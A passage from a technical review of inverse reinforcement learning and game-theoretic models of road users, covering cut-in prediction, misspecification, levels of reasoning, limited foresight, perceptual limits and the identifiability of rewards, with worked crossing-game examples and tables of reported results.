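They describe the constant as leaving the best behaviour unchanged with respect to the discriminator, which is true only for runs of fixed length. The constant is harmless if one only needs realistic traffic, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to infer the drivers' aversion to crashing from the learned reward.

Behaviour cloning is a fairly weak baseline because its errors compound over a long simulation. *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, 2025) found that supervised learning can compete with adversarial learning on highways. Adding a reinforcement signal reduced collisions but easily made the traffic less realistic in other ways. A low collision rate is therefore not enough to show that simulated drivers behave like real ones, who sometimes crash.

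### Predicting who will cut in

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used drone recordings of German motorways to study drivers who might move into a tight gap in the next lane. The model treats the driver who may cut in and the driver behind the gap as players in a game whose choices follow a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). It fits weights on chosen features such as safety, comfort and efficiency, without adversarial training.

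The table shows results on the test data. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins the model predicted. The physics-based model is an earlier game model whose payoffs come from standard formulas for acceleration and braking.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physics-based game | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| IRL, basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
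| IRL, more detailed features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| IRL, with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| IRL, with simulated outcomes | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

The best precision, 51.0%, and the best recall, 49.0%, come from different models, and the model with the best precision misses three quarters of the cut-ins. Only 21.5% of the samples are cut-ins, so always predicting staying in lane would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the models. Song reasonably defends the models' lower accuracy because a model that never predicts a cut-in is useless for safety.

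The comparison with the physics-based model is harder to accept, because the figures reported for that model are inconsistent. In 1,000 samples there would be about 215 cut-ins, and a recall of 39.0% means that the model predicted 84 of them. For its precision to be only 4.4%, it must have predicted about 1,900 cut-ins, which is more than the number of samples. Song also reports that the model correctly classified 74.3% of the cases where the driver stayed in lane, which together with the recall implies a precision of about 29%. The most precise IRL model would still be better, but by less than a factor of two instead of more than eleven.

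Song's results are also weaker evidence for game theory than the title suggests. In the three IRL models without simulated outcomes, cutting in has the same value whether or not the other driver brakes. The other driver's probability of yielding therefore cancels out, leaving essentially a logistic regression on the traffic situation, which includes the other car's speed and distance but no prediction of what its driver will do.

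The weights also need caution, because the fitting procedure restricted each one to between −2 and 2. Song reads a weight of 2.000 on safety as a sign that drivers cut in mainly when they feel safe, but 2 is the upper limit, so the data might have supported a much larger value. The weights on comfort and efficiency for staying in lane are also exactly 2.000, so their relative importance is unknown.

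Song also weighted errors on cut-ins 1.5 to 5 times as heavily in training so that the models would not ignore them. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, counting each cut-in five times would add log 5, or about 1.6, to the estimated advantage of cutting in, the same distortion as in the near-miss example. Song used a modified loss, so the exact amount differs, but the model does overpredict cut-ins, as Song intended. Overprediction is sensible for a warning system, but the weighting makes the fitted rewards a biased measure of how much drivers want to cut in.

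### Can good predictions confirm a reward?

Yu and colleagues could compare MA-AIRL's learned rewards with the true ones in the particle worlds because they had written the true rewards themselves. The true reward for a real road user, such as a cyclist in Vancouver, is unknown, so researchers judge the learned reward by how well the policies trained with it predict behaviour.

Even this indirect test can be hard to pass. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) argues that researchers should first check a driver model's tactical choices, such as whether to change lanes, and then its detailed control of the car. It tests an IRL driver model copied from an existing design for an automated car. The model made the right tactical choice in only 40% of its predictions, and its detailed control was inconsistent with that of human drivers.

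Small samples leave rewards especially uncertain for rare but important outcomes such as collisions. If 208 encounters between two road users each last eight seconds, at ten frames a second, they provide more than 33,000 individual steps of data. But the steps within an encounter are closely related, and there are only 208 outcomes. Suppose the encounters follow the one-shot crossing game in an LSBRE, where both players go, and so collide, 0.8% of the time. There is then about a 20% chance that the sample contains no collisions. In that case, maximum likelihood would push the estimated collision penalty up without limit, although the true penalty is 4. The model would still predict nearly all new encounters well, because collisions are so rare.

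Independent replication would help with some of these problems. Sayed and Alsaleh are both authors of every MA-AIRL study of shared spaces and near misses described here. The two theses on near misses each describe a congested intersection in Shanghai, so the studies may share a site. Later theses from the University of British Columbia also use MA-AIRL, including Abu Khuzam's *What is the impact of jaywalking on pedestrian interaction behavior?* and Alsharif's *A comparative analysis of distracted and non-distracted pedestrian dynamics in urban intersections*. According to *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), Lanzaro and Sayed extended the approach in 2025 to drivers and pedestrians in different environments.

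Because these studies share a team and a method, they are easier to compare, but any mistake in the tracking software, the simulator or the choice of baseline could recur in all of them. The motorcycle study's trajectories and code are available on request, but its videos are confidential. A separate team, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, used IRL in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* to estimate which features matter in real encounters between drivers and pedestrians. If different methods found similar trade-offs between delay and risk in the same recordings, those trade-offs would be less likely to be accidents of one algorithm.

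Even if the methods agreed, that would not establish people's motives, since they could all share the same mistaken assumption. For example, if cyclists slow down near pedestrians, a reward for keeping a distance can predict this perfectly, whether the cyclists are worried about hurting someone, falling off or being shouted at.

An experiment can test the inferred reward more directly by deliberately changing a motive. Kalantari and colleagues told every participant to imagine being late. If they had told only half the pairs to do so, a sound method should have estimated a higher penalty for delay in the hurried pairs and roughly the same penalty for collision in both groups. A lower estimated penalty for collision in the hurried pairs would have meant that the method failed to distinguish haste from indifference to danger, however well it predicted who crossed first.

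## What goes wrong when people do not reason as the model assumes?

An IRL method assumes a rule for how people act on their preferences, then infers which preferences would produce the recorded actions under that rule. If the rule is wrong, the model is misspecified. The method will often fit the recordings anyway, because it can adjust the reward to compensate for the wrong rule, but that reward will then misrepresent what people want.

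### A mirror at a blind driveway

Suppose a driver leaving a blind driveway and a pedestrian on the pavement play the one-shot crossing game without being able to see each other. They play the symmetric quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with a rationality parameter λ of 1, so each is just as likely to go whether or not the other does. An analyst who assumes LSBRE, in which players respond to each other's actual actions, will conclude that both slightly dislike going and do not care whether they collide.

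This follows from the equations, not from an experiment, but it shows how the error could affect a decision. Suppose the town asks whether a mirror opposite the driveway would prevent collisions. With a mirror, people could respond to each other, and under the true payoffs both would go in 0.8% of encounters instead of 11.3%. The fitted model predicts that the mirror would change nothing, because its payoffs give people no reason to look.

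The error should be smaller in recordings with many steps, because each player can respond to changes in the state caused by the other's earlier actions, which creates some dependence between them. A driver who brakes after seeing a pedestrian step out gives evidence of wanting to avoid a collision, even if the two choose independently at every instant. The amount of evidence depends on what each person could see and how quickly they could react.

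### Any behaviour can fit any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify the reward when the planner is unknown.

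Three explanations perfectly fit the behaviour of a driver who always stops for pedestrians. The driver may want nothing and simply have a disposition to stop, may enjoy stopping and do so whenever possible, or may hate stopping and always pick the worst available action. Filming the driver on other roads would not rule out any of these explanations, whereas a change of environment can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known.

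Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because each needs only a few lines beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so a driver who wants pedestrians to be safe is about as simple to describe as one who wants to hit them and is perfectly bad at it.

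They also conjecture, arguing informally, that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify the strength of each human bias. Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

The theorem applies only if the analyst allows every possible planner. Even a mild assumption, such as that people choose what they prefer more often than what they hate, excludes the driver who always picks the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. They note that people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. They describe earlier work by Evans and colleagues, who built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning,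 into the planner and inferred them together with the preferences. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. All these approaches add information that the recordings do not contain.

### Which mistakes are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong an assumption about people's choices can be before the conclusions fail, for a single decision-maker and unlimited data. Its strict test is whether the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Maximum causal entropy, the model behind AIRL, passes this test only if people actually choose by that rule, though the assumed value of λ can be wrong.

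A looser test requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. Boltzmann rationality is a close relative of maximum causal entropy in which people choose noisily now but value each action as though they would act perfectly afterwards. Skalse and Abate show that this model passes the looser test whenever people take every action at least occasionally and take the best action most often, whatever pattern their errors otherwise follow. A driver's habits or misjudgments would then do no harm to the inferred best policy, so long as the driver takes the best action in each situation more often than any other single action.

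The result does not hold for AIRL. A maximum causal entropy agent places value on having many acceptable options later, so its most frequent action is not always the best one. Assuming that people are perfectly optimal is even worse, because that model allows no errors.

Mistakes about the discount factor or the dynamics can be more serious, because even the looser test then gives no guarantee. In the corridor with two places, A and B, for example, the shaping reward gave 9 for walking from A to B and −1 for each later step spent in B. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to B and staying there is worth zero, so an analyst who assumes 0.9 could add any multiple of this reward to the estimate without affecting the fit. But the same plan is worth 5 to someone whose discount factor is 0.8, and −10 to someone whose discount factor is 0.95.

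Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies as the true reward does, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. They prove that an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics. They also prove that a tiny error in the estimated behaviour can lead to a reward that is almost the reverse of the true one.

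These worst cases arise when a person is nearly indifferent between two actions. Two drivers who go 50.1% and 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the first slightly prefers going and the second slightly prefers yielding. A driver who stops for pedestrians 98% of the time would not be misread in this way.

Skalse and Abate add that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the bad cases, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. AIRL's state-only reward is such a restriction. Under the conditions in which state-only AIRL otherwise recovers the true reward exactly, we can repeat the matching argument with two different discount factors. The learned reward is then

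g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ_true / γ_assumed) V(s)

up to a constant, where V is the value of the state to the demonstrator. Suppose a pedestrian's discount factor is 0.9 per step and the analyst assumes 0.99. The learned reward for each state is then too low by about 9% of that state's value. If being at the far kerb is worth 5 more to the pedestrian than being at the near one, the learned reward understates its appeal by 0.45. The bias is real, but it shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one.

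### Careful choice or strong preference

A wrong λ leaves the ranking of policies intact but distorts comparisons between people. Suppose a driver and a pedestrian have the same payoffs, including −4 for a collision, but the driver chooses carefully, with a λ of 2, and the pedestrian carelessly, with a λ of 0.5. An analyst who sets λ to 1 for both will estimate the collision payoff as −8 for the driver and −2 for the pedestrian, and wrongly conclude that the driver minds collisions four times as much. Each person's estimated payoffs are still in the right proportion to one another, because the estimated gain from going first is also doubled for the driver and halved for the pedestrian.

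Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to estimate both the reward weights and the temperature, 1/λ, of players in a QRE of a two-player zero-sum game. Only the ratio of the weights to the temperature can be inferred from behaviour, so they estimate this ratio by least squares. They then assume that the overall size of the weights is known and obtain the temperature by division. They prove that the answer is unique if the players do not choose uniformly at random and the effects of the reward features can be told apart. The error halves when the amount of data quadruples.

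The estimated temperature therefore depends on the assumed size of the reward. If the assumed size is twice the true one, the estimated temperature also doubles, while the relative weights stay correct. In simulations, Virk and colleagues found that the relative weights remained accurate even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten. An economist who pays players in a laboratory game might reasonably fix the size, but nobody knows the size of a pedestrian's reward.

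Even the relative strengths of one person's preferences can be estimated wrongly if λ changes with the situation, as the laboratory experiments on congestion suggest it does. Suppose drivers choose with a λ of 1 on a clear road but only 0.5 when a pedestrian suddenly appears. An analyst who assumes λ is always 1 will correctly estimate their dislike of delay, which shows up mainly on the clear road, but will estimate their dislike of collisions, which shows up mainly in emergencies, at half its true strength.

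### Guessing what the other person will do

QRE and LSBRE also assume that players judge each other correctly. Level-k models instead assume that people think only a limited number of steps. A level-0 person treats the other as a stationary object. A level-1 person expects the other to be at level 0 and responds to that, a level-2 person expects the other to be at level 1, and so on. The quantal version adds the usual logistic noise at each level.

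Thinking one step further can make a person bolder or more timid. In the crossing game with λ at 1, a level-0 player assumes that the other will stay put and goes 73% of the time. A level-1 player expects the other to act like a level-0 player, and so goes only 6.6% of the time. A level-2 player expects the other to act like a level-1 player, and so goes 66% of the time.

Suppose the true payoff for a collision is −4, and an analyst who knows every other payoff estimates this one by assuming that the players are in a QRE. If both players are at level 1, each hardly ever goes, even though the other hardly ever goes either. A QRE can explain this only if they have an enormous fear of collisions, so the analyst estimates the payoff at about −55. If both players are at level 2, the estimate is about +0.5, as though they would rather collide than give way.

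In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) estimate each driver's intelligence level together with the rewards. For every encounter, the program starts by treating all levels as equally likely. After each half-second step, it raises the probability of the levels that would have made the driver's action likely. It then adjusts the reward weights to make the recordings more probable, giving more influence to the more likely levels, and repeats the process.

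The method was tested on recordings of cars forced to merge into an occupied lane, with 30 encounters for training and 15 for testing. One rival method assumed that every driver does exactly one step of reasoning about the other. Another gave each driver the other's recorded path in advance, much as replay does.

| Assumption about drivers | Correct decisions to yield or not | Average distance from recorded path |
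|---|---:|---:|
| Levels differ and are inferred | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone thinks one step | 73% | 17.38 |
| Each knows the other's path | 60% | 24.02 |

The test used only 15 encounters, so the gap between 93% and 73% is about three encounters. Neither competing model is an equilibrium model, so the comparison does not show that levels of reasoning predict driving better than QRE or MA-AIRL would.

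The inferred motives are more revealing, because they changed with the assumption about how drivers reason, even though all three methods used the same recordings and the same features (progress, comfort and safety). When each driver's level of reasoning was inferred, the merging driver balanced all three features, while the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. When every driver was assumed to think one step, both seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. When each driver was assumed to know the other's path, the weights for the driver in the lane depended on the random starting point of the calculation and emphasised either safety or progress. An analyst would therefore have to decide how these drivers reason before saying whether they care about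 safety.

The method holds each driver's level constant throughout an encounter. Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seem to compete for an advantage at the start of a merge, which a constant level cannot represent.

### How far ahead people look

People also differ in how far ahead they plan. A driver who looks two seconds ahead will not yet brake for a pedestrian three seconds away. An analyst who assumes unlimited foresight may conclude that the driver cares little about hitting people.

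Kim and colleagues let foresight vary with the situation by mixing planners that look between 2 and 10 steps ahead in the pedestrian-crossing game and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead in the highway game. They also tested simpler versions, which helps identify the source of the improvement over standard AIRL. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the player's in new scenes.

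| Model | Crossing game | Highway game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner, fixed foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of planners, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of planners, varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary from moment to moment added about 3 points in the crossing game and 4 in the highway game. In the crossing game, limiting foresight alone had already produced most of the total improvement. Behaviour cloning, which does not model planning, still predicted individual actions best.

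It is less certain that the model measures foresight. Each planner adds up the rewards within its window and adds a learned estimate of those that come later, so even the planner with the shortest window takes the future into account. Near vehicles, the model relied more on short windows in the crossing game and more on long ones in the highway game. People whose inferred foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores in the game. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by putting the same people under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred foresight shortens.

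Changing the planning model affected the inferred motives less here than in the merging study. Rewards from the new model and from standard AIRL correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game, nearly as strongly as rewards from two training runs of the same model.

Some people plan around the mistakes they expect to make. In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe a tired captain who can sail to any of three ports. Port A is worth 10, port B 5 and port C 1, while straying into dangerous water carries a penalty of 100. A captain who never erred would take the narrow channel to A, but this one expects to make errors and takes the more forgiving route to B. Çelikok and colleagues prove that standard IRL, which assumes an optimal demonstrator, excludes the captain's true reward however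 many voyages are in the data. Standard IRL can fit the voyages only with some other reward, such as one that makes B the favourite port.

Maximum causal entropy allows for errors, but its agents do little to avoid situations where an error would be disastrous. Suppose a ship has four equally good moves, λ is 1, and one of the moves becomes fatal. The value of the ship's position then falls by log(4/3), or about 0.29, whether the penalty is 100 or a million, because the model's agent would almost never choose the fatal move. A real captain who makes that move by accident 1% of the time would lose an average of 1 with a penalty of 100, and 10,000 with a penalty of a million. Similarly, if a pedestrian keeps away from the kerb for fear of stumbling, AIRL would probably infer a dislike of the kerb itself.

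### Pedestrians who are not looking

MA-AIRL assumes that pedestrians weigh the risk a car poses, which they cannot do if they have not noticed it. Alsharif applied the method to distracted and attentive pedestrians at two intersections in Vancouver, and the model of distracted encounters performed worse than the model of attentive ones.

Distracted pedestrians walked more slowly, came closer to vehicles, and rarely yielded or changed direction. When pedestrians were attentive, their minimum distance from the vehicle was 30.2% greater on average. Conflicts were also 46.5% less severe, measured by time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. Drivers often slowed down around distracted pedestrians, so they seem to have recognised the risk.

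The model's assumption about attention could be wrong, which would explain the poorer performance, but distracted people may also just be harder to predict. Alsharif suggests only that attentive behaviour may be easier to predict.

Inattention could distort the estimated reward. Suppose a pedestrian in the crossing game responds to the driver's actual action with λ at 1, but one time in ten fails to notice the car and acts as though the driver had yielded. When the driver goes, the pedestrian also goes 8.9% of the time, instead of 1.8% with full attention. An analyst who assumes full attention will estimate the pedestrian's collision payoff as −2.3 instead of −4. If the pedestrian misses the car half the time, the estimate is −0.5. A town might then try to persuade pedestrians to value their safety more, when they already value it but don't always notice cars.

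### Modelling eyes and legs directly

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) argue that if an IRL model of traffic gives people perfect information, its learned reward may misrepresent how real road users decide. They instead write a simple reward by hand and model in detail what people can see and do.

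In the model, a pedestrian and a driver each receive 40 points for getting across, minus half a point for every second taken, and lose 40 for a collision. The driver loses 30 for failing to yield at the zebra crossing, and the pedestrian gets small rewards and penalties for moving forwards and for leaving the crossing. Each sees the other's position with an error that grows with distance. The pedestrian also chooses where to look, and sees a car less accurately the further it is from the centre of their gaze. Both combine successive observations into a best estimate of the other's position and speed.

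The model also limits movement. Pedestrians can change speed only between steps, and doing so takes effort. A car approaches the driver's intended acceleration gradually. Reinforcement learning trains the two policies together, and the researchers then fit eight numbers to the recordings, the population average and spread of each of four visual and motor parameters.

They compared versions of the model on 34 encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds, each lasting six seconds.

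| Model | Average position error (m) | Final position error (m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.92 | 11.54 |
| No limits | 5.17 | 11.79 |
| Visual limits only | 4.60 | 11.36 |
| Motor limits only | 5.61 | 9.41 |
| Both | 2.87 | 5.41 |

Combining motor limits with imperfect vision worked much better than using either alone. Without motor limits, simulated pedestrians could dash across with no penalty, so they always crossed first. With only motor limits, simulated drivers braked early and sharply. Adding imperfect vision made their braking more gradual, as in the recordings.

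The full model still has an important weakness. It usually had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real vehicle had done so. The researchers also fitted and tested the models on the same 34 encounters, although the ranking stayed the same when they held back a third of the data. Behaviour cloning is a weak baseline with so few examples, and the researchers did not compare the models with MA-AIRL.

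Someone who wants to know what people value needs to infer the reward, but this approach assumes the reward and estimates people's limits instead. A mistake in the assumed reward can therefore distort the estimated limits. If real pedestrians fear collisions more than the penalty of 40 implies, the fitted model might represent their caution as poor eyesight. The model also doesn't clearly separate limits from preferences, because it treats the effort of changing speed as a motor limit but includes it as a penalty in the pedestrian's reward.

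Unlike rewards, visual and motor limits can be measured separately, for example with eye tests and reaction times. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the time penalty along with the limits, but training became much slower and less stable. An analyst could instead measure the limits first, hold them fixed, and use the recordings only to infer the reward.

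## Can watching people interact show how they would respond to something new?

Even if the analyst's model of how people choose is correct, including each person's rationality parameter λ, recordings of two people interacting may not show what either would do if the other began to behave differently.

### Two pedestrians at a blind driveway

A pedestrian walks past the same blind driveway every day. They cannot see whether the driver is pulling out, but they know from experience that the driver goes 20% of the time and yields the rest. With the payoffs of the one-shot crossing game, a pedestrian who goes rather than yields gains 1 if the driver yields and loses 4 if the driver goes. The average gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the pedestrian goes half the time.

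A contrary pedestrian might instead gain 4 by going when the driver goes and lose 1 by going when the driver yields. Their average gain from going is also zero, so they go half the time too. We could not distinguish the two pedestrians using recordings with this driver, however many we had. But if a new driver goes 90% of the time and λ is 1, the ordinary pedestrian loses 3.5 on average by going and goes only 3% of the time, while the contrary pedestrian gains 3.5 and goes 97% of the time.

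An analyst could reasonably rule out contrary pedestrians, but many plausible rewards would remain. If x is the gain from going when the driver goes, and y is the gain when the driver yields, the original recordings show only that

0.2x + 0.8y = 0

A pedestrian with x = −1 and y = 0.25 fits this equation as well as one with x = −4 and y = 1. With the new driver, though, the first would go 29% of the time and the second 3%.

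Recordings with the new driver give another equation, 0.9x + 0.1y = −3.5, and only x = −4 and y = 1 satisfy both equations. This works well only if the two drivers behave quite differently. If the new driver went 25% of the time, the ordinary pedestrian would go 44% of the time and the contrary one 56%. An analyst would then need about 250 encounters to tell the two pedestrians apart with reasonable confidence.

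The ambiguity arises here because the pedestrian cannot see the driver. Under LSBRE, players respond to each other's current actions, so an analyst can sort the recordings by what the driver did and estimate x and y separately, provided the driver sometimes goes and sometimes yields. In longer encounters, the ambiguity returns even when people can see each other, because a pedestrian who steps out is relying on what the driver will do over the next few seconds. The recordings only show how pedestrians choose when drivers follow their usual habits.

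### Sets of rewards that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards that make the observed policies an equilibrium. This set can be very large for Nash equilibria. Suppose a driver always goes and a pedestrian always yields. For the driver, Nash equilibrium requires only that going is at least as good as yielding when the pedestrian yields. It puts no limit on the driver's payoffs when the pedestrian goes, because that never happens, so the set includes rewards under which the driver enjoys collisions.

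Goktas and colleagues show that the payoffs that fit the observed behaviour can form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. They do in the driveway example, where averaging the payoffs of the ordinary pedestrian and the contrary one gives a pedestrian with no preferences, who would go half the time whatever the driver did.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in some games, a program can pick a reward from the exact feasible set, compute an equilibrium for it, and still end up with policies that are far from any equilibrium of the true game. Under the true rewards, some player could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating from these policies. When γ is 0.99, this is on the scale of 100 steps' worth of reward.

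Entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each player's objective, reduces this problem. The players are then in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which each player takes every action at least occasionally, so the recordings contain some evidence about every action. In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from a QRE correlated better with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium. The QRE rewards also created no new equilibria without randomness.

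They add that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but this is true only with enough noise. The one-shot crossing game has three QREs at a λ of 1, and it has a single QRE only when λ is about 0.88 or less. An analyst who recovered the payoffs perfectly might still not know which equilibrium people would settle into after a change.

Data from a QRE also determine less than the full reward. When λ is 1, Freihaut and Ramponi's condition for a reward to be feasible is

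r̄(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here r̄ is the player's reward averaged over the other player's policy, as in the driveway example. V can be any function of the state, which is the same ambiguity as in reward shaping. In a game with 100 states and five actions for each player, one player's reward has 2,500 values, but that player's policy gives only 500 equations.

We can determine a player's average reward up to a constant by watching the player face two opponents who change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. But the theorem behind this requires the average reward to be the same against both opponents. That condition would usually fail at a crossing, because a driver who goes more often changes the pedestrian's average reward as well as the dynamics.

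Freihaut and Ramponi can recover the full reward if it is the sum of two separate terms, one for the player's own action and one for the other player's, and if they have data from two suitable environments. Under such a reward, the pedestrian would gain the same amount from going whatever the driver did. The reward therefore leaves out collisions, which depend on what both people do.

Rare actions make recovery harder even when the theory allows it. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest probability with which either player takes any action. If the rarest action becomes half as common, the bound rises sixteenfold. This is only an upper bound, so fewer samples may be enough, but it also assumes that the analyst can test any combination of state and actions in a simulator.

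### Predicting behaviour with new partners

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their method, which infers each player's reward separately. For one-shot games, they prove that behaviour learned from these rewards is also close to an equilibrium under the true rewards. The proof covers reproducing what the players did, but not predicting what they would do with different partners.

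One example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. In the demonstrations, one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. For the driver who went straight, the method inferred a reward of 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving, whatever the other driver did. This reward reproduces the demonstrations, but two drivers who both followed it would crash every time.

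Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues propose a stricter test, called player-agnostic rationality. Whatever policies the other players follow, the best payoff under the learned reward must be close to the best payoff under the true reward. As defined, the test compares only the sizes of these payoffs, not the actions that earn them. The contrary pedestrian's payoffs are the ordinary pedestrian's with "go" and "yield" swapped, so both have the same best payoff against every driver. A learned reward could therefore pass the test and still predict the opposite of what people do. It would be safer to compare the best actions as well.

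An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by assuming enough about the reward that the recorded behaviour determines the rest. In an auction, for example, a bidder's reward is what the item is worth to them minus the price they pay. Only the item's worth is unknown, and under mild assumptions the analyst can work it out from the bidder's behaviour against one set of rivals. Similarly, an analyst who already knew that going gains the pedestrian 1 when the driver yields could work out the loss of 4 from the original recordings at the driveway. But if the analyst wrongly assumed a gain of 0.25, the estimated loss would be 1.

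### Learning enough to make a decision

An analyst often needs to know only enough about people's preferences to choose a good policy. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability and study it in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They measure how much the leader loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the follower's true one.

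Suppose an automated taxi company uses the blind driveway and wants pedestrians to yield as often as possible. Its recordings all come from cars that go 20% of the time. If pedestrians are ordinary, the company's cars should always go, and pedestrians will yield 98% of the time. If pedestrians are contrary, they will yield only 2% of the time under that policy, but 73% of the time if the cars always yield. The company cannot tell from the recordings which policy is better.

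Bergerault and colleagues' proof works in the same way. For any fixed leader policy, they construct two followers who respond identically to that policy but in opposite ways to any change in it. When the leader goes 20% of the time, these followers are the ordinary and contrary pedestrians with payoffs a fifth as large. No leader policy is close to the best for both. Because the two followers produce identical data, a learning method behaves the same way in both cases, even with unlimited data, and so must fail at least half the time with one of them. Failure here means a loss of more than about 0.08 when λ is 1 and the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

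In other games, watching one fixed pair of policies is enough. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the analyst needs at least d equations to find all the weights. Observing one leader policy gives n − 1 equations when the follower has n actions. A pedestrian with two actions therefore gives one equation, which is enough to find one unknown gain but not two.

### Changing the policy in order to learn

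Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader vary its policy to learn the follower's reward. Their method works as follows:

1. Try a range of policies, so that the data contain some evidence about every weight.
2. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood.
3. Find the policy that should reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain.
4. Use that policy once, record the follower's response, and return to step 2.

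A moderate policy can be more informative than an extreme one. Suppose the taxi company already has plenty of recordings from cars that go 20% of the time, and it currently estimates that pedestrians are ordinary. By the method's criterion, its next cars should go about 68% of the time. If they always went, ordinary pedestrians would yield in 98% of encounters, and such uniform responses would reveal little about exactly how much they dislike collisions.

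After K observations, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K with high probability, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of √(d/K), so the bound's dependence on K is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee requires a long initial phase when preferences are strong. One factor in its length is exp(2λS), where S is an upper limit on the overall size of the weights. For the ordinary pedestrian's gains of −4 and 1, this factor alone is about 3,800. Bergerault and colleagues' experiments used an initial phase of 50 observations or none at all, and the choice made little difference.

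The theory also assumes that the follower's rewards are linear in known features and that the follower chooses by the logistic, or softmax, formula with a known λ. Linearity is a mild assumption, because an analyst can give every combination of actions its own feature. But this can greatly increase d, and with it the amount of data needed.

The follower must also know the leader's current policy, which is a harder condition to meet in traffic. Someone who meets a taxi once can't know that it goes 68% of the time. The method would suit cases where the same people pass regularly and have time to learn each new policy, or where the company announces its rule. Bergerault and colleagues also restrict the theory to one-shot games and leave encounters with many steps as an open problem.

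### Rangers and simulated poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on an anti-poaching problem set in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The map comes from records of elephant movements, but the poachers are simulated. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers respond by choosing one of 23 places to hunt. The poachers' reward has three unknown weights, which apply to the value of a site, how much of it the patrol covers, and the product of the two. In the true reward, full coverage removes two thirds of a site's value.

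Over 50 runs, the active method roughly matched or beat every alternative at choosing patrols for the original objective. The alternatives included picking a new patrol policy at random each time, picking one at random and keeping it, and learning from rangers who already played an equilibrium. The reward learned by the active method was more clearly useful when the rangers' priorities changed. Across ten new objectives chosen for variety, patrols planned with it lost less than those planned with the alternatives.

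This experiment does not test the impossibility result, because with 23 possible responses and only three weights, even a single patrol policy would normally supply enough equations. The benefit of choosing policies actively was better estimates from a limited number of observations.

The advantage is clearer in an artificial game where only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's payoffs, so the follower's response to any other action reveals nothing. The active method quickly found the informative action, while methods that chose policies at random learned slowly. The difference grew as Bergerault and colleagues added more uninformative actions.

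### Why an accurate copy can be exploited

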